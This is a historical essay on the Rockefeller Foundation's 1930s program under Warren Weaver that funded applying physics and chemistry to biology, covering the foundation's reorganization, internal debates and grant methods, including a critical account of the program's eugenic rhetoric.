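# The Rockefeller Foundation's interwar program that helped create molecular biology

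## Biology and private science funding before 1932

Between 1933 and 1951 the Rockefeller Foundation, a grant-making philanthropy in New York, paid scientists to apply the methods of physics and chemistry to biology. Warren Weaver, a mathematician who took over the foundation's Natural Sciences Division in 1932, designed and led the program. In 1938 he coined the name "molecular biology" for the work it supported. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the program's premise was that biology had unanswered questions and that physics and chemistry had better-developed tools. People who want to create research fields deliberately still cite the program because the foundation seems to have backed a field before it had a name and withdrawn once others would pay for it. The foundation holds it up as an example in its guide to building networks. In May 2026 *Turning risk appetite into impact*,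 an article in the research-history newsletter FreakTakes, urged donors with new AI fortunes to copy Weaver's approach. How much the program deserves this reputation depends partly on the state of biology when it began and on who else was funding the field.

### What biologists knew in 1930

Molecular biology studies macromolecules, the very large molecules in living cells, and the mechanisms in which they take part. Proteins are chains of smaller units called amino acids, folded into definite shapes. They do most of a cell's work, and some of them, called enzymes, speed up chemical reactions. Nucleic acids, such as DNA, are chains of units that each carry one of four chemical bases. In the simplest case, a gene is a stretch of DNA, and the order of its bases determines the order of the amino acids in one protein. Three bases specify one amino acid; CAC, for example, specifies histidine.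 In gene expression, the cell copies the gene into a related molecule, messenger RNA, and then builds the protein from that copy. DNA has two strands whose bases pair in a fixed way, so a gene can replicate with each strand serving as the template for a new partner. A mutation is a change in the DNA. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Biology* (2005) puts replication, mutation and expression at the center of the field.

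Biologists in 1930 knew almost none of this, but they did know that genes are carried on chromosomes, the threadlike bodies in the cell nucleus. Thomas Hunt Morgan and his colleagues had bred fruit flies for two decades and found four groups of traits that tended to be inherited together, matching the fly's four pairs of chromosomes. In 1916 Calvin Bridges, one of Morgan's colleagues, proved the connection by studying flies whose sex chromosomes had failed to separate normally, as the Nobel Prize's *Thomas H. Morgan* recounts. In 1927 Hermann Muller, a former student of Morgan's, reported that X-rays cause mutations, which gave geneticists a way to investigate how big a gene might be.

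Geneticists could use breeding experiments to locate a gene on a chromosome, but not to determine what it was made of or how a cell copied it. In 1936, Muller wrote that "the geneticist himself is helpless to analyse these properties further" and asked physicists and chemists to help.

Chemists disagreed about how large proteins were. The German chemist Emil Fischer had argued that proteins are amino acids joined end to end. Colloid chemistry, the study of particles too large to count as ordinary molecules and too small to see in a light microscope, suggested instead that a protein might be a loose clump of small molecules with no fixed size. The historian Robert Kohler, in *The Management of Science* (1976), notes that colloid chemistry was in vogue in biology and medicine as an explanation of the special properties of living matter. If proteins had no definite structure, an expensive instrument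 for determining their structure would be a waste of money.

Most biochemists who thought about heredity expected proteins to explain it. Proteins were highly varied, and each acted only on particular targets. DNA seemed simple by comparison. Phoebus Levene, who had identified its components, thought it was a short chain in which the four bases repeated in the same order. *Molecules, Cells, and Life*, Lily Kay's survey of the American life sciences, describes how the belief that proteins explained all biological specificity eclipsed research on nucleic acids during the 1930s. The geneticist Jack Schultz was one of the few who disagreed. A funder who asked the leading biochemists of 1930 where to look for the gene would mostly have been told, wrongly, to look in proteins.

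Universities also had no obvious place for anyone who wanted to combine these subjects. Biochemistry was prosperous by the 1920s, but outside a few universities with strong agricultural ties, it developed in medical schools, where physicians' concerns shaped it. Biophysics barely existed as a profession. The University of Pennsylvania, the California Institute of Technology and the laboratory at Cold Spring Harbor set up biophysics units in 1928, but ten years later Weaver still called the field "an orphan subject" that able young physicists avoided because it offered so few permanent jobs. Kay finds that biophysics did not become a proper discipline until well into the 1950s.

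Fields at this stage are often described as "pre-paradigm," a term the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn used for immature sciences whose workers do not yet share basic concepts, methods or standards of success. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, competing schools in such a field make little progress together because they spend much of their energy arguing over fundamentals. The pre-paradigm period ends when one school solves a shared problem so impressively that people leave the other schools to join it. Its solution becomes a paradigm in Kuhn's narrower sense, a model piece of research that suggests new puzzles and ways to attack them, and gives everyone a standard for judging the results.

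Some fields of biology already had a paradigm, or a model for research, by 1930. Geneticists who crossed flies and mapped genes in Morgan's manner knew what a good result looked like, and chemists who purified enzymes were in much the same position. But there was no paradigm for studying what a gene physically is. Geneticists could not answer that question through breeding experiments, biochemists were studying proteins, and few physicists had tried to answer it. Weaver would therefore start with several working sciences and a gap between them, which is probably easier to fund than a field where nobody agrees on what a good result would be.

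### Who paid for academic science

Before the Second World War, the American government and American industry both spent more on research than the foundations did, but on work they designed and carried out themselves. Kohler argues that the most important patrons of university scientists were the large private foundations, above all Carnegie and Rockefeller. This was fairly recent in the life sciences, where the government had been the main supporter early in the century, mostly to help farming. Private money took over much of the support for non-agricultural research after Andrew Carnegie and John D. Rockefeller founded their large general-purpose philanthropies, the Carnegie Corporation in 1911 and the Rockefeller Foundation in 1913.

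Rockefeller's fortune also paid for the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, which is easy to confuse with the foundation. The Institute, founded in 1901, was a laboratory in New York with its own scientific staff, including Levene. Simon Flexner directed it for more than thirty years and let department heads pursue whatever basic problems they thought important. It later became Rockefeller University. The foundation was a separate body that gave money to others and ran public health campaigns. Weaver's program belonged to the foundation alone.

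For years the Rockefeller philanthropies kept research and giving separate. The Institute did research, while the foundation and its sister boards supported teaching and the practical use of knowledge. In 1916 a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science asked the foundation for $50,000 to distribute as individual research grants, and the foundation refused. Kohler notes that the request was modest in *A Policy for the Advancement of Science* (1978), a study of how this policy changed.

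The first large Rockefeller sums for university science came from two of the Foundation's sister boards. The General Education Board, founded in 1903, worked to reform American colleges, and the International Education Board, created in 1923, extended that work abroad. Wycliffe Rose, who had made his name fighting hookworm in the American South, directed both from 1923 and unexpectedly became a fervent supporter of the physical sciences. His policy was to "make the peaks higher" by funding the strongest institutions as models and leaving competition to improve or eliminate the rest.

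By Kohler's figures, little of this money went to specific research projects. From 1923 to 1929 the International Education Board granted $16 million for the natural sciences, of which 1.6 percent, or about $256,000, went directly to research. Two institutions received 98 percent of what it spent in the United States. The General Education Board put $12.2 million into the natural sciences and earmarked 1.1 percent, about $134,000, for research. Nine institutions received 98 percent of its total. Nearly all the money that did not go to research paid for buildings and endowment.

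These percentages measure who made the choices, not how much research the boards made possible. A capital grant, meaning money for buildings or endowment, left the recipient in control, whereas a project grant, the kind Weaver later used, paid named scientists for a specified piece of work. But a new laboratory or a larger endowment supports research for decades, and Kohler thinks the boards' grants stimulated university science departments enormously.

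### The fear of dictating to scientists

The foundation's trustees had reasons to prefer the hands-off method. They could justify so much private wealth only by doing a great deal of public good with it. But they were unelected, and their right to influence national institutions was unclear and, before the First World War, bitterly controversial. In the foundation's early years, the federal Commission on Industrial Relations investigated it after a violent strike at the Colorado Fuel and Iron Company, in which the Rockefellers had a financial interest. The foundation gave up a planned program of research on industrial relations and avoided economic and social questions for years afterwards.

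A grant to a particular scientist under a general plan might look like "dictating the course of scientific research," while a grant to a university for a physics building looked neutral. The foundation did support individual young scientists through fellowships, but it let committees of the National Research Council, a body of scientists set up during the First World War, choose them. The trustees wanted to avoid appearing to direct research, and as conservative men of affairs they also disliked planning on principle.

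Some objections to research grants were unrelated to public criticism. Rose, and Abraham Flexner of the General Education Board, dismissed grants to individual investigators as academic charity, unworthy of a great foundation with duties to all of society. Jerome Greene had rejected research grants as early as 1913 because he feared that the foundation would have too little influence over the scientists who received them. Weaver would need a method that addressed both objections.

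By the mid-1920s, though, the old method of funding buildings was becoming less effective. American universities awarded 615 doctorates in 1920 and more than five times as many in 1940, and their budgets grew along with their enrollments. Eight private universities already had endowments of between $20 million and $69 million. Raymond Fosdick, a trustee and chief counsel to John D. Rockefeller Jr., wrote in 1927 that the foundation's money had become "relatively insignificant" beside the cost of higher education. A foundation with a fixed endowment could no longer influence the whole system by putting up buildings, and it had to concentrate on something narrower if it wanted to keep its influence.

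The boards also interfered with one another's work. In the summer of 1926, Edwin Embree of the foundation discussed biology at Cambridge University, one man from the International Education Board discussed medicine there, and another discussed the natural sciences. A fourth Rockefeller program, in the social sciences, had a representative on the Cambridge staff. Scientists could not always tell which board had promised them what.

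Embree's errand was part of the foundation's first attempt at a biology program. He had headed a new division since 1924 and proposed to build up "human biology," which for him covered heredity, racial mixing, brain physiology, sexuality and mental hygiene, and was meant to help solve social problems. The trustees were unenthusiastic. "I have not succeeded in visualizing clearly just what is intended," Simon Flexner told the foundation's president. Embree got money for a few projects, including buildings for two marine biological stations and Robert Yerkes's work on apes, before Fosdick decided in late 1926 to drop the program, which left no one at the foundation in charge of biology. Kohler blames the failure on both Embree's poor judgment and the plan itself, which came just as eugenics was losing prestige and academic genetics was gaining it.

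### The reorganization of 1928

Fosdick spent much of 1927 trying to divide the work among the boards by level of education, with colleges under one and graduate study under another. This failed because universities teach subjects like physics at every level, so any such division split them. In October he tried dividing the work by function instead. One body would advance knowledge and see to its application, and another would spread it through schools and colleges. Kohler suspects that Fosdick took the idea from Embree and two allies, because they had proposed a very similar scheme to him on October 17 and he was circulating his own version within about two weeks.

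In the 1928 reorganization, the foundation took over most of the other boards' work in science and emerged with an endowment of $225 million and an income of about $8 million a year. It now had divisions for the natural sciences, the medical sciences, the social sciences, the humanities and medical education. Its stated purpose was "the advancement of knowledge." In practice, it favored research over teaching, individuals over institutions, and specific, agreed projects over general support. Rose and Abraham Flexner, who had both bitterly opposed the change, retired that year.

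Fosdick's drafts sometimes grouped biology with medicine and agriculture and sometimes with the physical sciences. The trustees also considered a separate division of agriculture and forestry, but David Edsall, dean of the Harvard Medical School and an active trustee, advised against it, arguing that the fundamentals of those subjects lay within the natural sciences. In the end, biology went into the Natural Sciences Division as a pure science, which made it possible for a mathematician to take charge of it.

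Kohler thinks Fosdick and his colleagues had seen that no other major funder was likely to pay for university research if the foundation did not. Industry supported chemistry and physics, the Department of Agriculture supported farm science, and the leaders of American science had failed during the 1920s to find a way to get public money into university laboratories. Kohler infers this reasoning from the foundation's decisions, because neither Fosdick nor the foundation's president, George Vincent, put it in writing. They also made no survey of what universities needed or what other funders were doing. If Kohler is right, the foundation had very little competition in this work, and by his account that remained true for nearly twenty years.

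The new policy gave a lot of power to the officers, the salaried staff who would find and judge research. The trustees did not trust them with it, because they had watched the heads of the old boards turn their programs into private territories. Vincent and others persuaded the trustees to do without formal divisions, since the word suggested autonomy, but the foundation created them anyway. In October 1928 the trustees told the officers to avoid "grandiose, comprehensive plans" but also to take the initiative in proposing new research. Fosdick hoped that backing only the best scientists would keep the officers' influence small, but the officers would still steer science when they chose the best people in one field over the best people in another.

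### Three years without a program, 1929–1932

Elsewhere in the foundation, the new arrangement quickly led to new programs. Edmund Day built a broad program in the social sciences, and Alan Gregg, who knew European medicine well, began assembling another around psychiatry and brain research. The Natural Sciences Division, however, went on much as before. Kohler reports that 67 percent of the $11.9 million it spent from 1929 to 1932 was capital investment. Most of the $1.63 million for research went to universities to distribute as they liked, and another $1.86 million went to National Research Council fellowships. Individual research grants came to $368,000, about 3 percent of the total, and most of those went to Europeans the foundation had learned of through Rose's old network. Marine biology and oceanography received more than a quarter of the division's money, while biology proper received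 about a tenth.

Frequent changes of director were part of the trouble. Max Mason, a mathematical physicist, directed the division from 1928 to 1929 and then became the foundation's president. He favored X-ray crystallography, which uses the way a crystal scatters X-rays to determine how its atoms are arranged, and he thought it might eventually be useful in biology. Two men from medical education filled in after him. Herman Spoehr, a plant physiologist, took the post in September 1930 and proposed a program in the basic sciences behind agriculture and forestry, including work on photosynthesis, enzymes and vitamins. At a two-day conference that October, the staff debated whether to fund training or research, and whether to keep strengthening the leading institutions or to support good individuals wherever they worked. Their only clear decision was to continue the fellowships.

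The division might well have focused on forests in the 1930s if Spoehr had stayed, but he resigned in August 1931. Mason wanted a physical scientist this time, and that autumn he chose Weaver, an old colleague from the University of Wisconsin.

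## Choosing biology and defending the choice, 1932–1934

Mason had first looked for a director at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The chemist Arthur Lamb showed some interest but would not give up research. Weaver, who had chaired Wisconsin's mathematics department since 1928, had less research to give up, and he regarded most of his own papers as routine solutions to particular problems. Kohler describes him as a conservative classical physicist who thought quantum mechanics, then the most exciting part of physics, was a passing fad. Mason had taught Weaver, and the two had written a textbook on electromagnetism. In 1924 they had also published a paper that turned out to contain the basic theory of the ultracentrifuge, a machine that spins a solution so fast that the large molecules in it settle out.

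The mathematician Mina Rees (1987) describes in *Warren Weaver*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, how Weaver came to take the job. Mason invited him to New York in the autumn of 1931. Weaver was happy in Wisconsin and reluctant to go, but the trip was free and he had never seen the city. He and Mason had often discussed what might happen if imaginative physical scientists turned to biology, and Weaver thought the biological literature was short of good ideas. When the trustees asked how the foundation should support science, he told them that the physical sciences had benefited from Rockefeller money but that the most striking progress would soon come in biology. He urged them to pay for a long-term program in "quantitative biology", which would apply the methods and machines of the physical sciences to biology's main unsolved problems. He also told them he was the wrong man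 to run it, because he had no training in biology.

They offered him the post anyway. Weaver wrote in his autobiography that he accepted because he was a good teacher and organizer but lacked the "creative spark that makes a good researcher," and had probably risen as far as he ever would as a professor of mathematics. He became director in January 1932. According to Rees, the division had about $2 million a year, a large share of the money then available for research in the United States.

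Kohler, who worked from the foundation's files, found that its turn to biology was less direct than Rees suggests. In Rees's account, Weaver proposed the change and the trustees adopted it. Weaver did come to New York convinced that the long-range future of physical science lay in its application to biology, but his first detailed plan, drawn up in the autumn of 1932, covered most of the natural sciences.

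### The plan of autumn 1932 and what Mason cut

Weaver had taken over a division that funded work in many fields. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1932* (1932) lists the division's grants, including those for instruments for an international study of the earth's magnetism and the aurora, the excavation of early human remains near Peking, an observatory in Ohio, low-temperature physics at Princeton and a marine biology station in Naples. The foundation directly administered 132 science fellowships that year, 98 of them in the physical sciences.

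The new plan was more orderly but hardly narrower. Weaver proposed four major sections: the mathematics, physics and chemistry of "vital processes"; the same three sciences applied to the earth and atmosphere; genetics; and quantitative psychology. He added minor sections on the structure of matter, on physical and colloidal chemistry, and on probability and statistics. The foundation's larger ambition to build a "science of man," including a scientific study of mind and temperament, unified these sections. The plan included the earth and atmosphere because they are people's physical environment, colloid chemistry because it was fashionable among biologists, and mathematics because every other science used it.

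Mason removed psychology and all the minor sections. He kept vital processes, which included genetics, and the earth sciences, though he made clear that he considered the earth sciences marginal. He also ruled that a project had to bear directly on the program to qualify, however interesting it was.

These cuts probably helped Weaver, though they removed the fields he knew best. Kohler thinks that earth science and colloid chemistry would have been diversions. Colloid chemistry might have been worse, since its followers doubted that proteins had any definite structure, and much of the program's later success came from people who assumed that they did. But Mason cut it to shrink an ambitious plan in a lean year, not because of its view of proteins, so at least some of the focus that people now admire in the program came from a shortage of money.

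Weaver explained the choice of field in the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1933* (1933). The division had previously looked for outstanding people and institutions, with only some preference among fields. Now the officers would choose a field first, then look for the best people within it. Weaver wrote that even an outstanding project was no longer enough to earn a grant, because the foundation's money would "lose significance through scattering." A field had to contribute to human welfare in a basic way, and it had to be developed enough to merit support but undeveloped enough to need it. The grants also had to pass what funders today would call a counterfactual test, by producing progress that "otherwise would not take place within a reasonable time."

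Weaver thought biology met his criteria because it had moved beyond observing and classifying to detailed measurement, as physics and chemistry had done many years before. But the earth sciences, as he described them, met the criteria about as well. He wrote that researchers had neglected the subject because it was popular to work on the atom or the cosmos, and few people studied the less spectacular problems in between. Better weather forecasts would have obvious practical value, and some of the work needed international organization, for which scientists naturally turned to bodies like the foundation. Someone who applied Weaver's criteria without knowing his preferences could have chosen meteorology. Kohler concludes that the choice was historically contingent, since several alternatives were open between 1929 and 1932 and biology won because Weaver preferred it and thought it promising.

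The earth sciences got $23,300 in new money in 1933, including $8,300 for research flights at MIT that measured the upper air. The trustees ended this line of funding in 1934.

The division's spending changed more slowly than its stated policy. The Rockefeller Foundation reported $807,250 in new natural science grants for 1933. About a quarter of this, $211,000, went to vital processes. Nearly $373,000 went to the former program, for purposes such as a physiology building in Utrecht, a journal of biological abstracts and support for European scholars who had lost their posts. Of the 89 fellows the foundation supported directly, 64 were still in the physical sciences, almost the same proportion as the year before.

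### Shelter under psychiatry

In Weaver's original plan, vital processes linked the physical sciences to the psychiatry program that Alan Gregg ran in the medical division. Mason's cuts removed most of the rest of the plan, which unintentionally left Weaver's program overlapping with Gregg's in almost every area. Weaver was also new to biology and relied heavily on Gregg's experience.

In December 1933 the foundation's officers presented the two programs to the trustees as one. It covered "psychobiology" (psychiatry and the physiology of the nervous system), hormones, vitamins, the effects of radiation, the biology of sex, embryology, genetics, the physiology of cells, biophysics and biochemistry. Weaver and Gregg divided the work by how close it was to medical use, not by academic discipline. Gregg took the closest subjects, and Weaver took those that needed more basic research before doctors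 or psychiatrists could use them.

This division of labor suited how people at the foundation then thought about usefulness. Kohler explains that they distinguished science that was ready for application from science that was not yet ready, rather than sharply separating pure from applied science. Weaver could therefore fund basic research on enzymes or genes and still say, honestly enough, that he was working toward the relief of mental illness.

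Kohler calls the arrangement "administrative shelter" for a new and vulnerable program, and thinks it was probably critical to Weaver's later freedom to support biochemistry and genetics. His main evidence is what happened to the earth sciences, which had no such protection. He doubts that an open attempt to support the physical sciences would have done any better in 1933 or 1934. The comparison with the earth sciences is suggestive, but it rests on one small line of grants that Mason had never much wanted. Weaver's behavior is better evidence that the alliance was partly one of convenience. By 1935, with the trustees' approval, he was moving away from psychobiology, and he was rather relieved when the foundation later took away his responsibility for hormones and sex research.

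He needed the protection because the Depression had damaged the reputation of physics and chemistry. During the boom of the 1920s, people had credited the physical sciences with industrial growth. Now many blamed them for unemployment, and some proposed a moratorium on research so that society could catch up with technology. Public goodwill shifted toward biology and the social sciences, and some physical scientists turned to those fields for problems that would restore their standing and let them continue their research.

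Weaver turned this public reaction against physics into an argument for his program, which would pay for more physical science provided that scientists used it to study life. In January 1933 he wrote that people understood and controlled inanimate forces better than animate ones. If so, halting research would leave people with powers they could not manage, and they needed better knowledge of themselves. That knowledge would have to come from biology and psychology, and biology in turn needed the techniques of mathematics, physics and chemistry.

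### How Weaver sold the program

Weaver made the case most fervently in a progress report of February 1934. He wrote that one was tempted to blame the physical sciences for a situation that man had "neither the wits to manage nor the nerves to endure." He then asked whether a new biology could enable scientists to develop genetics far enough "to breed, in the future, superior men," learn enough about sex to bring it under rational control, and find treatments for the mental and physical disorders caused by faulty glands. He also asked whether psychology could become a tool for everyday use, and whether people could learn enough about their own vital processes "to rationalize human behavior."

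Weaver published nearly the same questions in the Rockefeller Foundation's annual report for 1933, including the one about breeding superior men. He toned down the question about sex, which had been described to the trustees as a "dangerous" aspect of life, and extended the one about vitamins to ask whether science could "nurture a race sufficiently healthy and resistant." In the foreword, Mason wrote that the foundation was choosing fields that bore on human behavior, "with the aim of control through understanding."

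The idea behind this language was that exact science could properly study human beings. The Rockefeller Archive Center quotes a November 1933 paper, *The Science of Man*, in which Weaver disputed the old view that thinking, reproducing and dying raised problems mostly "outside the range of rational analysis." By his reasoning, a chemist studying an enzyme and a psychiatrist studying a patient were part of the same enterprise. Weaver also counted eugenics, the improvement of the human stock by selective breeding, among its eventual benefits.

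It is hard to tell from the speeches alone how literally to take him. Kohler presents the rhetoric mainly as a response to the mood of the Depression, though he also thinks that Weaver, Mason and Fosdick sincerely believed science could make people more rational and better adjusted to modern life. Lily Kay later argued that the social aims were central to the whole program.

None of the Rockefeller Foundation's new natural science grants in 1933 was for human breeding. The largest award for vital processes that year was $65,000 to the National Research Council's Committee for Research in Problems of Sex. Most of the research the committee had supported concerned hormones and reproduction in animals, but its members saw this as preparation for work on humans and planned to move in that direction. Thomas Hunt Morgan's biologists at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) received $50,000,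 partly to investigate what happens between the genes in a fertilized egg and the organism's finished traits. Another $50,000 went to biology at the University of Chicago. A laboratory in Maine that bred mice for genetic research received $11,000 because bank failures in Michigan had cut off its usual donors.

Gregg's medical division came closer to eugenics than its partner did. In 1933 it paid $3,000, under an earlier commitment, to the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute of Anthropology, Human Heredity, and Genetics in Berlin, a center of German eugenics. The money was for research on twins and on how poisons affect the hereditary material.

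The eugenic aims were real, and Weaver was willing to publish them, but they are a poor guide to what his grantees did in the laboratory. They caused him trouble because he was promising so much. In March 1934, a month after the progress report, Fosdick invited Weaver to his home and warned him against presenting the program to the trustees with too much zeal. Fosdick also worried that some of the projects were "bizarre" or "esoteric." At least one 1933 grant plausibly fits that description. The foundation gave $10,000 for a survey of research on "mitogenetic rays," an extremely weak radiation that the Russian biologist Alexander Gurwitsch believed living cells gave off. Some investigators had tried to repeat his experiments, failed to detect the rays and concluded that they did not exist. The chemist Linus Pauling, whose work on the structure of molecules became one of the program's great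 successes, received the same amount that year.

### The appraisal of 1934

The trustees had approved the joint program in December 1933 without apparent controversy, but at the same meeting they set up a committee to consider whether the whole foundation needed a new direction. They had reason to worry about money. The yield on the foundation's securities had fallen from 6.59 percent of book value in 1929 to 4.21 percent in 1933, and the crash had left those securities worth too little to sell. The cost of winding up programs from the 1920s was also about to peak.

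Some trustees doubted that research was the right use of whatever money remained. Ernest Hopkins thought the foundation was investing so heavily in the remote future that "civilization may never reach the future." He wanted a large part of the money to go to a study of crime.

Fosdick chaired the committee and wrote its report more or less alone. He asked a panel of scientists for opinions on Weaver's program and chose Simon Flexner of the Rockefeller Institute to lead the panel. Kohler suggests that Fosdick may have picked Flexner because he knew Flexner was unsympathetic.

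Flexner argued that physical and chemical methods were general tools and did not amount to a "new program." This is a serious objection, because choosing tools does not settle which questions to study with them. Weaver's best defense was that some biologists could not make progress without these tools, as was the case for geneticists trying to find out what a gene was made of. But that defense works only where a missing technique is the obstacle, and someone still has to judge whether that is true in each field.

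Flexner also thought that the foundation's money would distort research. A plan favors some subjects and leaves out others, so scientists would drift toward the favored ones to get grants rather than out of interest in the problems. He suspected that officers "captivated by their own notions" had already pressed their ideas on individual laboratories, and he doubted that either side could stay neutral when one had so much power. Asked how he would have voted as a trustee, he said he would have accepted parts of the program but not the whole. He thought some projects had received grants more because they fit the foundation's scheme than because they were feasible.

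Weaver would have agreed with Flexner that his grants changed what scientists worked on. In 1936 he conceded that much of the money had paid for more research of the usual kind, and he named as the program's major success certain "reorientations of interest" that would not otherwise have occurred. The two men disagreed about whether an officer in New York could pick better directions for biology than biologists would pick for themselves, and in 1934 there were few results to judge by.

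Flexner doubted the program partly because of the officers' backgrounds. He found "something anomalous in mathematicians and physicists dominating in a wide way research" in biology and medicine. Weaver had raised the same doubt about himself in 1931.

Henry Dakin, who ran a private laboratory in physiological chemistry, objected to all planning and asked for "less plan" and "more scientific opportunism." He argued that when outsiders set the problems, scientists compete for tangible results and research begins to resemble a business. William Howell, a retired physiologist from Johns Hopkins University, also feared that favored programs would damage the independence of science. But he did not want the foundation to follow scientific fashion, as he thought it had in the past. He proposed that it set some long-range goals and endow a few strong universities to lead the work, which would have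 meant a partial return to the methods of the 1920s.

Flexner and Dakin had a personal stake in the freedom they were defending, because both had built their careers on it. Fosdick attributed some of the criticism to an "old row" between supporters of research institutes and supporters of universities. That explains why Flexner cared so much, but it does not show that he was wrong.

### An ordinary idea and an unusual job

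Flexner also complained that Mason regarded the program as a significant innovation, "which it can scarcely be said to be." Kohler's research supports him. The belief that each science advances by becoming more like chemistry, then physics, then mathematics was common and went back to the nineteenth-century philosopher Auguste Comte. By the early 1930s, reformers inside biology were saying much the same thing as Weaver. Morgan and his school expected the next major advance in genetics to be a chemical understanding of the gene. Embryologists were looking for the chemistry of development, and discoveries about hormones had moved the study of glands from the clinic to the chemical laboratory. Physicists such as Niels Bohr and Max Delbrück went further than Weaver and hoped for a quantum revolution in biology. Professional biologists had heard these hopes before and knew how difficult the research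 was.

According to Kohler, Weaver made a new kind of job for himself, "manager of science." Rose had left the choice of research to the universities. Weaver drew up a plan for a large area of science, worked out which parts were weak or promising, and looked for people to do research that fitted it. Directors of industrial laboratories also managed research, but they managed their own employees, while Weaver was trying to guide academic scientists employed by many universities in several countries. He was not quite alone, since Walter Fletcher was doing something similar in Britain as secretary of the Medical Research Council.

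Weaver's lack of biological training, which Flexner counted against him, may have helped here. A biochemist in the same post might well have tried to strengthen biochemistry. Weaver thought about large problems and whichever techniques might help solve them, and he had no department to protect. The trustees liked this. In 1930 one of them, speaking of physics, chemistry and the other established subjects, had asked Gregg, "Isn't it about time we forgot those names and scrambled the whole thing?"

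### Fosdick's answer

Fosdick told a fellow member of his committee that he "got very little" from the panel's reports beyond a general feeling that the program was good if properly limited. He thought the reorganization of 1928 had settled the argument over planning. Advice from David Edsall, the Harvard dean and trustee, whom he consulted privately afterward, seems to have influenced him more.

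Edsall supported Weaver. He had told the new president of Harvard that applying physical science to biology and medicine would produce many important advances over the next generation. But he thought Mason and Weaver were promising too much, especially, it seems, about hormones and sex, where drug companies and newspapers were already announcing miracle cures. He saw no dependable evidence that large sums would bring quick results. He expected a "slow, painstaking accumulation of knowledge" that would probably prove profoundly important within a few decades. He was willing to pay for promising work even when expensive or risky, but he opposed rushing into a comprehensive plan in the hope that money alone would produce discoveries. His timetable turned out to be a good one, as James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA nineteen years later.

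In his report of December 1934, Fosdick conceded Flexner's point about distortion almost entirely. He wrote that when a foundation announces an interest in a subject, plenty of institutions will "develop a zeal" for it, and that even well-meaning trustees may choose unwisely. His remedy was "critical judgement, common sense, wide understanding and eternal vigilance." He proposed no outside reviewers and no funds outside the officers' control. This did not answer Flexner's objection, because Flexner had asked what would restrain officers who believed too strongly in their own plan, and Fosdick relied on those officers to be careful. On Weaver's program, he followed Edsall and recommended that the foundation proceed tentatively, with "a detached and healthy kind of skepticism."

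Fosdick also thought that the foundation had become too enthusiastic about research and should do more to apply existing knowledge. Weaver's division received little of this criticism. Fosdick directed the demand for relevance mostly at the social sciences, and he wanted more psychiatry in the medical sciences.

The spending cuts that the trustees approved then gave the officers more control, although Flexner had wanted less management of science. The foundation abolished the "fluid" research grants that universities had spent as they liked. It trimmed the fellowships that National Research Council committees awarded in mathematics, physical science and medicine. It ended grants to scientifically backward institutions, and it told the officers to close its older general programs as quickly as its obligations and dignity allowed. People outside the foundation had been allocating much of the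 money that was cut. Most of what remained was for the special programs, in which the officers chose the projects. The trustees urged the officers to use grants for individual research as much as possible within those programs. The trustees also barred larger budgets and large new projects, but they left the policy of concentration intact.

In the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1934* (1934), Mason announced "increased emphasis on special fields" and on "realistic research" that met recognized needs. He still described the biology program as a study of physical and mental growth, which kept its link with psychiatry in public view. At the trustees' urging, Weaver changed the program's name from "vital processes" to "experimental biology." Fosdick's draft report had included a statement that the foundation would not promote research as an end in itself, but this was removed before the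 report passed. The trustees met on December 21, 1934, and six days later Weaver wrote to W. E. Tisdale, one of his officers in Europe. Kohler cites this letter as evidence that Weaver took the outcome as permission to concentrate further on basic biology.

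## How Weaver picked grants and named the field, 1933–1938

After 1934 Weaver was free to choose most of his division's projects, but he had to find them in sciences he had never studied. Kohler notes that Weaver needed a staff who could judge research, personal contacts in eight disciplines, and some idea of whose opinion to trust in each. At first he relied on the judgment of outsiders, mainly committees of the National Research Council, which already chose fellows and distributed the foundation's money for research on sex and on the effects of radiation. He considered asking for six more committees, in fields such as genetics and nutrition, to survey their fields and suggest people, while the officers made the decisions. As he grew more confident, he relied less on committees and looked for projects himself.

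### Visits, diaries and proposals

The Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1938* (1938) lists only four officers for the division: Weaver, his associate director Frank Blair Hanson, and two assistant directors, Harry Miller and W. E. Tisdale. According to the foundation's guide to networks, Weaver's team made 531 visits to 312 laboratories in its first three years, across the United States and 17 European countries. The team averaged three or four visits a week but fewer than two per laboratory, so the officers must have judged many laboratories from a single visit.

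The foundation's officers recorded what they learned in diaries. The Rockefeller Archive Center holds Weaver's diary for 1935 and 1936, which covers interviews, university tours and a trip to Europe that took up most of May 1935. The center describes his 1937 diary as a record of each interview and visit. According to the foundation's guide, these notes helped Weaver follow the progress of a whole field and connect research in different places. The guide presents the visits as a way to build a network, but the foundation also used them to assess applicants. A scientist showing Tisdale around the laboratory knew that the foundation might pay for the next three years of work. In 1934, Simon Flexner had doubted that either side could stay neutral in such a meeting.

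Weaver's rule was to choose fields first and then the best people within them, but he allowed some exceptions. Looking back in the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1958* (1958), he quoted the program's original policy statement, which said that nobody was wise enough to specify every desirable feature of a program and called for a small sum for "unpredictable but unquestionable opportunities." By his account, such exceptions received 4 percent of the program's money between 1932 and 1958.

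Once an officer had found a promising scientist in a favored field, the two could work out a project together. Kohler says that Weaver could often discreetly influence the plan at this stage. In the 1938 report, Fosdick compared private and public support for medical research. He wrote that a government usually fixes the purpose, then the amount, and then picks the staff, while a private funder can find able people and build the research around their talents. Weaver's method fell between the two, since he fixed the general purpose when he chose the field but let the choice of scientist shape the project.

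The trustees then voted on the money. They were a weak check on the officers' scientific judgment, because their experience was in fields like law and business, and for years the officers explained little to them before the vote. No panel of outside scientists scored the proposals. Kohler contrasts this with the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, the large government funders of the postwar years, where peer review limited what an officer could do alone.

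### Why Weaver came to rely on project grants

Weaver came to rely on project grants, but he first hoped to work mainly through grants to institutions, which committees at each university would divide among its scientists. He planned to combine these with fellowships, project grants and small grants-in-aid. Each form of support gave the foundation's officers a different kind of control.

A capital grant left control with the university, so the foundation's officers had little further say once they had chosen the university. A grant to a university research committee was similar, except that the money ran out and the university had to ask again. Both were easy enough for a foundation without expert staff to administer.

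A fellowship let the foundation choose a young scientist and a field of training, but not control the fellow's later career. The officers at first thought that committees of experts should make these choices. By 1938 the officers were running 81 fellowships themselves, nearly all in experimental biology. Five years earlier, most of the fellows had been in the physical sciences. The foundation still paid for another 53 fellowships that the National Research Council awarded, mostly in other sciences.

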